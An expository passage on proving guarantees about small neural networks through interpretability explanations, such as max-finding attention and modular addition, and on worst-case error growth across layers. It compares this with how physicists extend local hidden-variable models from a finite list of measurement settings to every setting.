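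They studied the weights and found that these networks give the most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. Attention produces a weighted mixture of what each position contributes, so they could prove that a network that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, is also right on the more varied sequences that combine them. Further shortcuts like this one used more of the explanation.

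| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is not exact, and the proof has to use worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves out. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fitted the explanation more closely gave better guarantees. The guarantee therefore measures the explanation's quality without depending on a choice of test inputs.

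Small errors add up quickly in a proof that assumes the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, their proof had to allow for the worst combination of the resulting errors. This put the upper bound on the total error orders of magnitude above its true value, which made the guarantee worthless.

Later studies extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. The paper's own explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs than the earlier ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally proved how an MLP layer adds numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Earlier researchers had either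 treated that layer as a black box or run it on every input.

People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to generate them from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers. If layer l can stretch a difference by at most a factor K, then

error after layer l ≤ K × error before it + new error in layer l.

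If each layer can double an error (K = 2), an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even if no layer added new error. In the study's small story-writing models, the limits were informative within a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

### From a few settings to every setting

Physicists have a better way to extend a result from a few tests to all of them. Some entangled pairs are so noisy that a local model can reproduce the results of every measurement on them. Proving this requires a model that covers infinitely many settings, but a computer can search for one only at a finite number. In 2016, Daniel Cavalcanti and colleagues and, independently, Flavien Hirsch and colleagues published methods that extend a model from a finite list of settings to all settings, though they require adding noise.

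Bell's sign model, which matches the singlet state along three perpendicular axes, shows how this works. To extend it to a setting a, with components a₁, a₂ and a₃ along those axes, each side follows this rule:

1. Choose axis i with probability |aᵢ|/√3 and give the sign model's result for that axis, reversed if aᵢ is negative.
2. If no axis comes up, give +1 or −1 at random.

The rule always works, because the sizes of the three components never add up to more than √3. It is also local, since each side uses only its own setting. The average result along a is the right combination of the averages along the axes, divided by √3. This division happens on both sides, so the correlation is −⅓ cos θ at every angle. The faded pairs that Bell compared with his sign model have this same correlation, so a local model accounts for them at every setting.

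A longer list of settings needs less noise. If every direction is within an angle r of a setting on the list, the correlation shrinks by a factor of cos r for each side. For the three axes, r is 54.7 degrees and the correlation keeps a third of its strength. With r = 10 degrees, which takes fewer than 200 directions, it keeps 97%. The starting model must match the quantum predictions at all of those settings. No local model can do this for the singlet state, so the physicists start from a pair that is already noisy. In 2017, Hirsch and colleagues used this approach to show that a local model exists for every spin direction if the correlation has at most about 68% of its full strength, while the CHSH inequality rules out a local model above 71%.

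The extension works because quantum averages follow an exact rule: the average along any direction is a weighted sum of the averages along three axes. The penalty for a gap of size r between settings therefore shrinks in proportion to r², and directions in space form only a two-dimensional surface. A network's outputs follow no such rule, so the auditor has to rely on L. Her penalty shrinks only in proportion to r, and the space she must cover has as many dimensions as the network has inputs.
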